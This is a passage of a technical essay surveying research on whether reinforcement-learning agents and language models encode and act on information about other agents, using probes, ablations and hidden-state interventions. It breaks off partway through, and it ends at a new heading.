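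The training history also fits a habit. The ramps were there from the start, but hiders began locking them only about 10 million episodes after seekers had learned to use them. The hiders might still have been predicting what seekers would do, since a network might learn to predict only the kind of behaviour it has met. Their skill also carried over fairly well from training with two ramps to games with three or four, so they can't have been repeating a fixed series of movements. But a general rule about ramps would work just as well in those games as a prediction about seekers.

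Replacing the seekers with ones that never use ramps would not separate the two explanations. Seekers are frozen during preparation, so the hiders cannot see that the strategy has changed, and even a hider that predicts would expect the usual behaviour. The test has to change something the hiders can see during preparation. For example, researchers could add a wall that cuts the seekers off from both ramps but not from the hiders, and give a single hider too little time to both lock the ramps and finish a fort. A hider that predicts what the seekers can do should leave the ramps alone and build, while one that follows the rule should still lock them. Training must not have included such walls, or the hiders could have learned a separate rule for them. Baker and colleagues report no test of this kind.

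In one variant, where seekers score by collecting food and hiders score by preventing it, the hiders clearly respond to the seekers' positions. The researchers expected the hiders to build forts around the food, but they searched the room for the frozen seekers, pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The hiders must have used information, at least in the ordinary sense of "information", about where the seekers were. But a hider can see the seeker it is pushing, so the strategy needs little memory of unseen agents.

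### Transfer tests without other agents

Baker and colleagues also tested whether training on hide-and-seek helped agents with five other tasks. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents first trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The reward for a state visited N times is 0.1/√N, so it falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

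| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Report how many boxes went left before disappearing | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
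| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower |

The shelter construction result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were too entangled with everything else the network had learned to be easily reused.

In four of the tests, the agents kept learning, so the scores reflect both what they had already encoded and how quickly they adapted. Object counting is the exception, because the researchers froze the policy network and trained only a small classifier on its recurrent state. The agent, fixed in place, watches six boxes move left or right at random until they disappear behind walls. Well after the last box disappears, the classifier must predict how many went left. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three"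 is right in 20 out of 64 cases, or 31% of the time. The classifier has its own layer of 64 units, so it is a nonlinear probe. One baseline uses the same classifier on a frozen random network.

Agents from the running-and-chasing phase did very well at counting, much better than all the baselines, but agents from later phases had lost this ability. But performance at lock and return improved with each phase and was 20% higher in the last than in the first, so the network didn't simply lose its memory as it learned to build. Perhaps tracking things that move out of sight matters more during a chase than after the hiders have locked everything in place, but the researchers don't test this.

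All five tests involve a single agent. The researchers filled the inputs for other agents with zeros, and their paper contains no probe for other agents' positions or intentions. A network with a good memory for boxes may not have an equally good memory for seekers, because it processes boxes and agents with different input weights, and a seeker matters to a hider in a different way from a box.

### Testing for the position of an unseen seeker

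No published study appears to have filled this gap. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) analysed four of the policies that OpenAI released, from the first four phases. They recorded 100 games with each and trained a model to group the games by how the agents behaved. The groups matched OpenAI's labels for the phases well, but the method uses only states and actions, not the agents' hidden states.

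A related experiment shows that such a probe could work. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents to hide objects from each other in simulated homes. A linear probe on the agents' recurrent memory located an object that had moved completely out of view with 64% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best alternative network. Again, the probe located an object rather than another agent. The hiders also evaluate hiding places by simulating a seeker's search, but with a built-in module.

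For OpenAI's agents, the missing experiment is to predict an unseen seeker's position from the hider's recurrent state. A good score would not be enough, because the hider may simply remember where it last saw the seeker. Let τ be the time of that last sighting, and let p and v be the seeker's position and velocity. Two simple estimates of its position at a later time t are

$$\hat p_t = p_\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat p_t = p_\tau + (t-\tau)\,v_\tau.$$

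Suppose the hider last saw the seeker at (2, 3), moving right by 0.1 metres per step, and 20 steps later the seeker is at (3.5, 4). The first estimate assumes the seeker has stayed at (2, 3), which is off by 1.8 metres. The second assumes it has kept moving at the same velocity and puts it at (4, 3), which is off by 1.1 metres. A probe should be more accurate than both estimates before anyone concludes that the network tracks the seeker.

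Even that comparison favours the probe slightly, because the probe can learn during its own training that seekers tend to head for forts. A fairer baseline would be the same kind of probe trained on the last sighting, the time since then, the hider's own position and the current range readings. The test should also leave out the preparation phase, when the seekers don't move, so their last-seen position is exactly right.

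If the hidden state did no better than this baseline, the network might contain only a remembered sighting. If it did much worse, the network would have discarded even that. This is plausible because hiders in a good fort have little use for the information. The training signal for the recurrent layer also reaches back only ten steps at a time, so nothing directly trains the network to retain a sighting for longer.

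An agent can play reasonably well using only last-seen positions. The simple evader in *AMBUSH* (2026), a study of teams of pursuers, stores the place where it last saw each pursuer and flees from all of these places, giving more weight to the nearest. The researchers wrote this rule by hand. They also wrote a more complex evader that accounts for where the pursuers will probably go next. Watching an agent avoid a hidden pursuer doesn't reveal whether it relies on last-seen positions or predicted ones.

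### Encoding whether one is visible

Hiding also depends on the other agent's line of sight, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) studied with different agents in *Visual Hide and Seek*. Their hider, whose network has no memory, learned from camera images to avoid a scripted seeker. When the seeker loses sight of the hider, it goes to the hider's last known position. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether the seeker was in the hider's view and whether the hider was in the seeker's. The table shows the probes' accuracy for four of the study's seven versions, with the accuracy for an untrained network in brackets.

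| Version | Average steps survived | Hider sees seeker | Seeker sees hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 90.8% (76.8%) | 75.2% (64.4%) |
| Seeker searches at random | 277 | 96.4% (77.8%) | 94.6% (64.9%) |
| Extra reward for staying out of view | 236 | 95.8% (77.5%) | 94.9% (66.2%) |
| Same extra reward, faster hider | 406 | 78.1% (72.2%) | 63.2% (60.0%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that hiders learn to recognise their own visibility. The gains over the untrained network are large in the middle two versions, and in one of these visibility was not part of the reward. But lines of sight often run both ways, so a probe for "the seeker sees me" may succeed just by detecting whether a seeker is in the picture. The nearly equal scores in the middle rows fit this explanation. A stricter test would use only images in which the seeker is visible and check whether the probe can distinguish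 a seeker facing the hider from one facing away.

The basic hider often ran with its back to the seeker. In that situation, a network without memory has very little information about the seeker, which may explain the lower score of 75.2%. More surprisingly, the fast hider's features contained barely more information about its visibility than those of an untrained network, yet it survived much longer than the slower hider with the same reward, because it was fast enough to react late.

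### Acting on what another agent can see

Labash and colleagues' food task separates the two lines of sight, because the reward depends on what the dominant agent sees, not on what the learning agent sees. They based it on experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees went for food that a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see. In the simulation, the dominant agent's policy is not learned. The dominant agent and the food start at random places within a five-by-five area.

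The most successful agent's observations and movements were both defined relative to its own position and direction. Its behaviour depended on the dominant agent's field of view. It took the food in 93.4% of cases where the dominant agent couldn't see the food, and stayed away in 99.3% of cases where the dominant agent could.

Labash and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. The probes worked for three of the four types of agent. Accuracy rose from the input to a peak around the last convolutional layer and the recurrent layer, then fell slightly near the output. The networks had thus made this information easier to decode linearly than it was in the input.

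However, making it easy to compute whether the dominant agent saw the food didn't guarantee success. When the researchers trained networks only to report this fact, those with a fixed map view did best, with over 90% accuracy after four passes through the data. Networks with the agent's own view reached about 83% after 20 passes. Yet agents with the map view did worse at the full task, probably because it was harder for them to turn the answer into movements.

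The task also has a geometric shortcut. The dominant agent sees 180 degrees, and there are no obstacles. If it is at d and faces in direction u, it sees food at f roughly when

$$(f-d)\cdot u > 0.$$

For a dominant agent facing east, this means only that the food is further east than the agent is. A network can learn this comparison for each of the four directions without learning anything that applies to sight in general. Labash and colleagues call the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of training on the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

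The shortcut fails when there are obstacles, because food can be in front of the dominant agent but hidden from it. *The SocialAI School* (2023) includes a similar task, with and without obstacles, in which an agent has to eat an apple while a peer isn't looking. Its agents made some use of information about the peer but did not perform as well as an agent trained with no peer present.

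## Whether agents act on what they encode about others

Linear probes could detect whether the dominant agent could see the food from activity in Labash and colleagues' networks, but this doesn't show that the agents used that activity. A network can encode a fact in several forms at once, and a probe may pick out one that doesn't affect the agent's behavior. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the network or its input.

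### Why decodable information can be idle

In many agents, the last step from the hidden state to an action is a matrix multiplication,

$$a = Wh + b,$$

where a contains a score for each action. Suppose the hidden state h has 256 entries and the agent has four actions to choose from. W then has four rows, and there are at least 252 independent directions v for which Wv = 0. Moving the hidden state along any of these directions leaves all four scores the same. A probe could decode a partner's destination perfectly from such a direction even though it has no influence on the agent's next action.

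Information encoded in a direction that doesn't affect the current action scores might still influence a later action. In a recurrent network, each hidden state helps determine the next one, so the information can pass into a direction that does affect the scores. But it may never influence an action, because it may just be left over from the input or serve a different output, such as the estimate of future reward that OpenAI Five computes from the same layer as its actions. Only the training procedure needs that estimate, so the policy may not use the information behind it.

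### Three ways to intervene

One kind of intervention removes a direction from the hidden state. If u is a direction of length 1, the altered state is

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). A more informative version replaces the value along u with a value c from a moment when the fact was different:

$$h' = h + (c - u^\top h)\,u.$$

With c = −2, the result is (−2, 4). Removal shows whether the agent needs something that lies along u. Replacement can show whether the agent behaves as if a different fact were true. Such behavior is much harder to explain as general damage.

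Researchers can also set single units to zero or hide the co-player from the agent's input. Hiding the co-player shows whether the agent needs information about it, but not where or in what form the network encodes that information.

Any of these changes can harm an agent's play just by disturbing the network, so researchers compare them with random changes of equal size. Matching the number of directions removed isn't enough, because some directions account for much more of the variance than others. A random direction in a 256-dimensional hidden state accounts for 1/256 of the variance on average, or about 0.4%, whereas a direction that researchers picked because it stood out might account for 10%. Removing one random direction would then disturb the network far too little for a fair comparison.

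Altering a hidden state may also produce one that the network never reaches in normal play, and its response to such a state may reveal little about how the network usually works.

### Activity shared by a chaser and an explorer

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, removed directions in this way from agents that play a chasing game on a ten-by-ten grid. An explorer tries to reach new squares, and a chaser tries to block it by colliding with it. Each agent observes its own position, and observes the other agent's position when the other is inside its seven-by-seven field of view. Each has its own recurrent network of 256 units. The researchers trained ten pairs for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps each, and ten more pairs in a "non-social" version with no reward for collisions and no view of the other agent.

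The trained chasers tended to move towards the explorer. Classifiers could use the agents' hidden states to detect collisions and whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. They could not decode the other agent's behaviour from the hidden states of the non-social agents, which is unsurprising because those agents never observed the other agent's position.

The researchers then looked for activity that the two networks had in common. Let X hold the chaser's activity, with a row for each time step and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the explorer's. After rescaling every unit to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they decomposed the matrix of covariances between the two sets of units:

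$$X^\top Y \;\propto\; W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^\top.$$

The first column of W_X gives a weight to each of the chaser's units, and the first column of W_Y does the same for the explorer. These weights make the two weighted sums covary as strongly as possible. Each later pair of columns also maximizes covariance, but in directions at right angles to the earlier ones. To see what chance would produce, the researchers repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time shifting one agent's activity in time by a random lag. They called a dimension shared if both its covariance and its correlation were above the 97.5th percentile of the values from the shifted data.

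Social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social agents, and their top dimension was more strongly correlated. Shared dimensions also appeared in three other games, including one where agents saw images and managed limited stamina.

Two agents' networks can share activity without either one representing the other agent. Suppose each network encodes only its own agent's position. If the explorer moves through columns 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the grid while the chaser follows through columns 1, 2, 3 and 4, their positions are perfectly correlated. The analysis would find a shared dimension even though neither network represents the other agent. It would also find one if both agents reacted to the same flashing light.

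Zhang and colleagues ran controls for both kinds of explanation. To test for common input, they gave the non-social agents the same view of the partner as the social agents, or a view of the whole arena, and found almost no shared dimensions. Common input alone therefore does not produce them. This control is less convincing if the agents received the new input only after training, since they would never have learned to respond to it. The researchers also report that the shared dimensions did not arise just from the two agents taking identical actions. But two agents' positions can be closely correlated even when their actions differ, as when a chaser turns a corner one step after the explorer.

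A regression gives better evidence. The researchers predicted each agent's activity from both agents' positions, actions and behaviours. They then shifted the partner's behaviours in time and measured how much worse the prediction became. The partner's behaviour explained some activity that the agent's own behaviour didn't, especially in the top shared dimension, and more in chasers than in explorers. However, the regression was linear, and a network can encode its own position in ways that aren't linear in x and y. Because the partner is usually nearby, some of that activity could look like information about the partner.

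For this regression, Zhang and colleagues used only the part of the hidden state that affects the output through the matrix W, so the information was not in the idle directions described above. In chasers, the partner's share of this activity grew during training, and chasers in which that share was larger made more collisions. Causation could run the other way, since a chaser that follows well also sees the explorer more often.

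The researchers originally developed the method for pairs of mice. They found shared dimensions in the prefrontal cortex when two mice could interact but not when a divider separated them. Removing such dimensions from a mouse's brain is technically difficult, which is one reason for studying artificial agents.

The researchers removed the top ten shared dimensions in the chasers just before the network computed its action scores. The chasers then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing 25 random components that accounted for about the same variance caused no significant loss of social behaviour.

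The ten dimensions evidently contain something that matters for chasing, but it may not be information about the explorer. They could also contain the chaser's own position, which it needs to steer. All three measures of behaviour depend on the explorer, so a chaser that steered worse in general would do badly on all of them. The chasers could also earn reward by reaching new squares, and counting those squares after the removal would have helped to separate the two explanations. The random components do little to separate them, because the researchers derived these components from activity they had scrambled in time. A stricter control would remove the same amount of variance from dimensions that encode the chaser's own position but nothing about the explorer.

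### Units for waiting and going ahead

A second study, by a team that includes some of the same researchers, used a cooperative game and altered single units. In Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, two agents occupy the two halves of an eight-by-eight grid. Each half has a "nose-poke" square and a water square, named after the equipment in a parallel experiment with mice. The agents earn reward only if they reach their nose-poke squares within two time steps of each other, and more when they then go to the water. Over an episode, the reward is

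$$R = 4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{step}},$$

so ten successful trials, four mistimed pokes and 100 other steps earn 40 − 2 − 10 = 28. The squares move after every success, which prevents the agents from just repeating a fixed route in a fixed rhythm.

The agents, which again had separate networks of 256 units, learned to poke and drink first independently and then together. Agents that were ahead developed a habit of pausing or stepping back until their partners caught up. After further training with a pool of partners, they could also cooperate with agents they had never met.

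Each agent receives both agents' coordinates as input, so it means little that its hidden state contains the partner's position. How the two agents' distances from their nose-poke squares compare is more important. Jiang and colleagues looked for "proceed" units, which are most active when both agents are close, and "hold" units, which are most active when the agent itself is close and its partner is far away. Both kinds were more common after cooperative training than before. The researchers then zeroed up to 40 units of one kind in each agent.

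| Units set to zero | Total pokes | Mistimed pokes | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fell by 73% | No increase | Fell |
| Hold | Little change | Rose | Fell |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Random units had little effect even when the researchers removed enough of them to match the variance of the hold and proceed units.

These results are more informative than a fall in reward, because the two kinds of unit had different effects, and each effect fits what the unit seems to encode. Without the hold units, agents poked too early, as expected if they had lost the information that their partner was still far away.

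The way Jiang and colleagues picked the units leaves some room for doubt, because they used correlations. Let s be the agent's own distance and p its partner's, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between them. Consider a unit that encodes only the agent's own distance and becomes more active as s falls. Its correlation with the signal for "hold", p − s, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0.71 if the two distances are unrelated and 0.32 if ρ is 0.8. Its correlation with the partner's closeness is ρ. When two agents have learned to approach together, a unit with no information about the partner can therefore pass for a proceed unit. Removing such units could reduce the number of pokes simply because the agent no longer registers how close it is to its own square.

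The result for the hold units is harder to explain this way, because the agents poked roughly as often as before but at the wrong times. The researchers also measured the share of the whole network's activity that only the partner's position could explain. This share was larger in cooperative agents than in agents that had only learned to act alone, so the cooperative agents' networks as a whole carried more information about the partner.

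Replacing the units' activity would be even more convincing than removing it. Researchers could record the hold units' activity while the partner is far away, then impose those values when the partner is close. If the agent then waited for a partner that was already there, that would be strong evidence that the policy gets the partner's position from these units. Altering only one agent at a time would also help, since the researchers disabled units in both agents of a pair.

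Even then, the evidence would concern the partner's current position relative to a target, which is part of the game state. The agent can work this out from a single observation, without predicting the partner's next move or remembering anything about the partner.

In the mouse experiment, when an opaque divider hid the partner, the proportion of recorded neurons that responded to the partner's position fell by 76%, while the proportion responding to the mouse's own position fell by 23%. Silencing the brain region for one second before a poke made success less likely, but silencing it afterwards did not affect the next trial. The silencing affected all kinds of neurons in the region, so only the experiments on artificial agents test specific units.

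*Learning to work with others*, a doctoral dissertation from UCLA, describes the same cooperation task and then a different network design with two attention heads, which are parts of a network that weigh different pieces of the input. Without being trained to do so explicitly, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the environment. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head or with a standard image-processing network. Disabling the first head could be a convenient way to test whether the agent acts on the information about the partner that this head provides. If it does, coordination should suffer, but the agent should still be able to navigate.

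### Hiding the other agent

Jiang and colleagues also removed the partner's position from the input of one or both agents. In either case, cooperative agents had far fewer successful trials. The same change made no difference to agents that had only learned to poke and drink alone. Agents trained without the partner's position from the start learned to get water independently but never learned to coordinate.

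The agents' estimates of future reward also depended on the partner. In cooperative agents, the estimate rose when the partner poked if the agent was one or two steps from its own nose-poke square. If the agent was further away, it couldn't arrive in time, and the estimate hardly changed. The network therefore combined the partner's action with the agent's own position, though the policy doesn't necessarily use this estimate.

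Hiding an opponent's position from an agent can improve the agent's play. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied contests between simulated humanoid robots, such as a runner trying to get past a blocker. They kept a trained agent fixed and trained an opponent specifically to beat it. This adversary often won by falling over and moving strangely on the ground instead of blocking, while the runner lost its balance. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner did much better against it, though worse against ordinary opponents.

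The runner's actions clearly depended on how its opponent moved. But if the runner had inferred what its opponent was able to do, it would have run past when the opponent was lying on the ground. It may instead have learned direct responses to the movements of ordinary blockers that failed when the movements were unfamiliar. Although the experiment can't show which facts about the opponent the network encoded, if any, it shows that an agent can use its observations of another agent poorly. Researchers therefore can't test for use just by checking whether the information improves performance.

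### Three corridors and a failed injection

The interventions so far concern another agent's current position or movement. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 post on a personal research blog, Cao describes a small exploratory test of whether an agent uses information about where its partner is going.

Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid, and each has to take one of three corridors to reach a goal at the top. Each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose points if they collide. The network has a memory laid out like the grid, with 32 numbers for each square. Cao trained a linear probe on this memory to predict which corridor the partner would take. Its F1 score was 0.344 at step 0, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 at step 5.

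By step 5, the partner may already be standing in front of its corridor. Cao reports neither a baseline that uses only the partner's position nor a probe of the raw observations, so the high score could reflect where the partner is rather than where it intends to go.

Cao then took the probe's weights for a given corridor, scaled them to match the size of the memory state and added them to the memory during an episode. If the agent relied on this direction in its memory, it should have behaved as if its partner were going to that corridor. The probabilities of its next actions shifted slightly, but its behavior stayed much the same.

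He measured the shift with the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after the injection. The KL divergence is positive whenever the probabilities differ at all, so almost any injection produces a positive value, and the effect has to be compared with that of a random vector. Only the injection for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than the random vector, 1.35 times as large. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the agent became more likely to avoid the corridor or to enter it.

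Cao thinks the most likely explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor differs from the one the policy reads. Suppose, for example, that two numbers in the hidden state each average +1 when a fact is true and −1 when it is false, with independent noise of variance 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first number ten times as much weight as the second. If the policy reads only the second, an injection of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that number by only 0.1, so it has almost no effect even though the fact is decodable and the policy uses it. An injection of the same length along the difference between the two average states would change the number by 0.71.

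Another possible explanation is that the agent still observed its partner after the injection, so new evidence could have quickly overwritten the false information. Also, in many episodes, an agent heading for the left-hand corridor should act the same whether its partner is going to the centre or the right. The experiment should test the agent only in situations where a different belief about the partner would change its best action. Finally, the agent may not have used the information it encoded about its partner. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Jenner and colleagues faced a similar problem in chess, where altering activity on the square of the opponent's reply had no clear effect.

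The two agents also shared network weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. An agent with a copy of its partner's network can rely on features it learned for choosing its own path, and these fit its partner's behaviour unusually well. Shared weights can't fully explain the probe's score, because the weights stay the same while the partner's private goal changes from episode to episode, so the agent has to pick up some clue from the partner's movements. But the result doesn't show that the agent could interpret the movements of a partner that chose its path differently. The chasing and nose-poke agents had separate networks, which removes this problem, although agents that train together can still adapt to each other's habits.

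Cao also tried an injection in Overcooked, adding a direction associated with dishes to an existing agent's hidden state. The team's score fell by 20 points. He couldn't tell why, because the 64 numbers in the hidden state didn't correspond to places in the kitchen or to particular cooks.

### Language models that play against others

Researchers can compare what a probe reads from a language model's network with the model's reports and actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* makes this comparison for three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played repeated games with two actions, a form of poker, and a party game in which one player secretly lacks a word that the others know.

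The researchers treated their probes' predictions of hidden facts, such as an opponent's private card, as the model's internal beliefs. They also asked the model to state its beliefs. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word task, for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

They trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw facts in the prompt to check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves. This predictor came close to the internal probe only for the opponent's strategy, which a player can estimate by counting past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, which requires a more complicated calculation.

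To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the resulting actions with the model's actions in a game where the belief was true. In about 70% of the repeated-game trials, the intervention moved the model's strategy closer to those actions, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the smallest model playing poker, the result was close to chance.

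Another test, which doesn't require finding the right direction, compares a model's play with the best action given its decoded beliefs. Suppose one action earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if it plays B, while the other action earns 3 and 5. If a probe decodes a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, the first action averages 4.8 points and the second 3.6. A model that chooses the second action 60% of the time averages only 4.08. The researchers calculated the best action this way, and it earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the repeated games. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded beliefs would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement.

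This shows that the models underused the available information, though they may still have used some of it. Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a larger effect on the models' actions but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. For GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

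Agents trained on a game may not show the same gap. The language models learned mainly from text and did not practise these games for reward. If a reinforcement learning agent loses points by failing to use information in its hidden state, training pushes its weights towards using it. A language model also has the rules and the complete history in its prompt, so it can choose a move by looking back at the opponent's past actions, without using an estimate of the opponent's strategy. An agent with only a recurrent memory has no complete record of those actions to look back at.

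### Controls for a convincing result

A stronger experiment could use the Overcooked kitchen and an agent that usually leaves the serving to a fast partner but not to a slow one. Researchers would find a direction in the agent's hidden state that distinguishes the two kinds of partner, then shift the hidden state along it toward "fast" while the partner is slow. The following controls would address the main alternative explanations.

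| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Find the direction in some episodes and intervene in others | The direction reflects accidents of the first set of episodes |
| Match the visible kitchen, the agent's position and its current job | The direction encodes the situation or the agent's own plans |
| Change random directions with the same variance by the same amount | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
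| Change a direction for another fact, such as whether the pot is full | Any meaningful change has the effect |
| Check that the agent can still walk, fetch and serve | The intervention damages the agent's general abilities |
| Use partners with separate weights from other training runs | The agent relies on habits that it shares with its partner |

The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several independently trained agents, since a single training run can produce an unusual network.

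The size of the effect also matters. Suppose the agent leaves the serving to a fast partner in 80% of matched situations and to a slow one in 20%. If writing "fast" into the hidden state when the partner is slow raises the 20% to 60%, the intervention has produced (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 67%, of the difference between a fast and a slow partner. If random directions raise it only to 25%, they produce 8% of that difference. A gap this large between the two interventions, with the agent's other abilities intact, would be good evidence that the agent acts on what it encodes about its partner's speed. If the intervention did no better than random directions, researchers should try other directions, such as the difference between the average hidden states for fast and slow partners, before concluding that the agent doesn't use the information.

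## Do proofs that general agents contain world models extend to other agents?

A theorem could show that every capable agent must have information about its partners, whereas an intervention shows only how one trained network uses such information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. In a game, the environment includes the other players, so the result might extend to models of them, but how far it does depends on the theorem's assumptions, several of which fail in many games.

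### What the theorem assumes and proves

Let P(s′|s, a) be the environment's transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agent always observes the full state.

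The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth is the number of steps in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

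The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

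$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error bound is 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even if δ is 0.9, the error at depth 1,001 is at most 0.07, so an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must still contain a fairly accurate model. The bound is much looser relative to P when events are rare. When P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the bound without knowing about a co-player's most unusual moves.

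A separate theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve on the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy is compatible with every value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability. This is because the agent only has to know which action is best, and if all the actions had the same effects, any choice would be best.

### Recovering the model from behaviour

The proof works by describing a procedure for extracting the model. To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s′:

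1. Offer the agent two alternative goals. For the first, it must begin with action a, then take action a in state s a total of m times, and arrive in s′ on at most k of those occasions. For the second, it must begin with some other action b and then do the same, but arrive in s′ more than k times.
2. Observe the agent's first action, which reveals the alternative it has chosen.
3. Repeat this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m, and note the first value, k*, at which the agent begins with a.
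4. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/m.

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and m is 20, which corresponds to a goal depth of 41. The chance of arriving in s′ at most five times is 42%, and at most six times is 61%. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 0.275. An agent with a δ of 0.3 might switch at k = 5, which would give an estimate of 0.225, because 42% is still more than 0.7 times the 58% chance of the better alternative.

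Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The mean error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents and shortest goals to 0.031 for the most trained agents and longest goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model in an agent that has one. It does not test the proof's claim about agents without an explicit model.

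The procedure uses only the agent's actions, so it works for any kind of network, even one whose weights are private. It also avoids an ambiguity that arises with probes, which may learn part of the world model themselves because they are trained on labelled examples. Since a network's activations produce its actions, the information the procedure recovers must be somewhere in the network.

The theorem doesn't show where the information is or what form it takes. The procedure gets each answer by giving the agent a different goal, and the relevant information may appear in the activations only when the agent has that goal. A linear probe on hidden states from ordinary play could therefore miss it. Conversely, if an agent has an accurate model of its environment but plans badly, a probe could find that model even though the procedure fails. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses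 its world model to plan.

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof only shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, so a goalkeeper that always stays in the middle of the goal would count as a model of the striker.

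### Averaging over the co-players' actions

In a game, the next state also depends on what the co-players do. Let P(s′|s, a, b) be the game's own transition function, where b stands for the co-players' actions, and let π(b|s) be the probability that they choose b in state s. The agent then faces the averaged transition function

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives this formula and notes that it is well defined only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. When they are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent environment, so the theorem applies if its other assumptions hold. The model it guarantees is a model of P̄.

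This model can include much about a co-player. Suppose the state includes the co-player's position, and each of its possible moves takes it to a different square. If the co-player goes left 70% of the time when the pot is full, P̄ includes that probability. Applying P̄ repeatedly gives a forecast of where the co-player will end up, which is what Matiisen and colleagues' probes tried to predict in the landmark task. An agent that contains P̄ has enough information to make this forecast, though it may never do so.

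But P̄ describes only the co-player's effect on the next state, and co-players with different goals can have the same effect. One may stand in a doorway to keep the agent out and another to wait for the soup. If they move in the same way, P̄ is the same for both.

P̄ may not even separate the co-player from the rest of the environment. Suppose an agent's attempts to get through a door fail half the time. The co-player might be holding the door shut on half of the attempts, or the lock might jam half the time while the co-player does nothing. P̄ is 0.5 in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a common approach in which an agent treats the other players as another source of noise in its environment. An agent that did this perfectly would learn exactly P̄.

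No published work appears to extend the theorem to several agents. The closest is probably *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026), which separates the two factors in the sum. Ghosh and colleagues train a model of the game's own dynamics on recordings of several agents, and whoever uses the model supplies the other agents' policies. The separation is possible because the recordings include every agent's actions. The researchers made the recorded agents act at random some of the time, because recordings of a co-player that always does the same thing in a given situation don't show what would have happened if it had acted differently. In three coordination tasks, the model became more accurate as they added more randomness. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only one agent's choices, so it can recover the sum but not the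 two factors.

### Two co-players at a door

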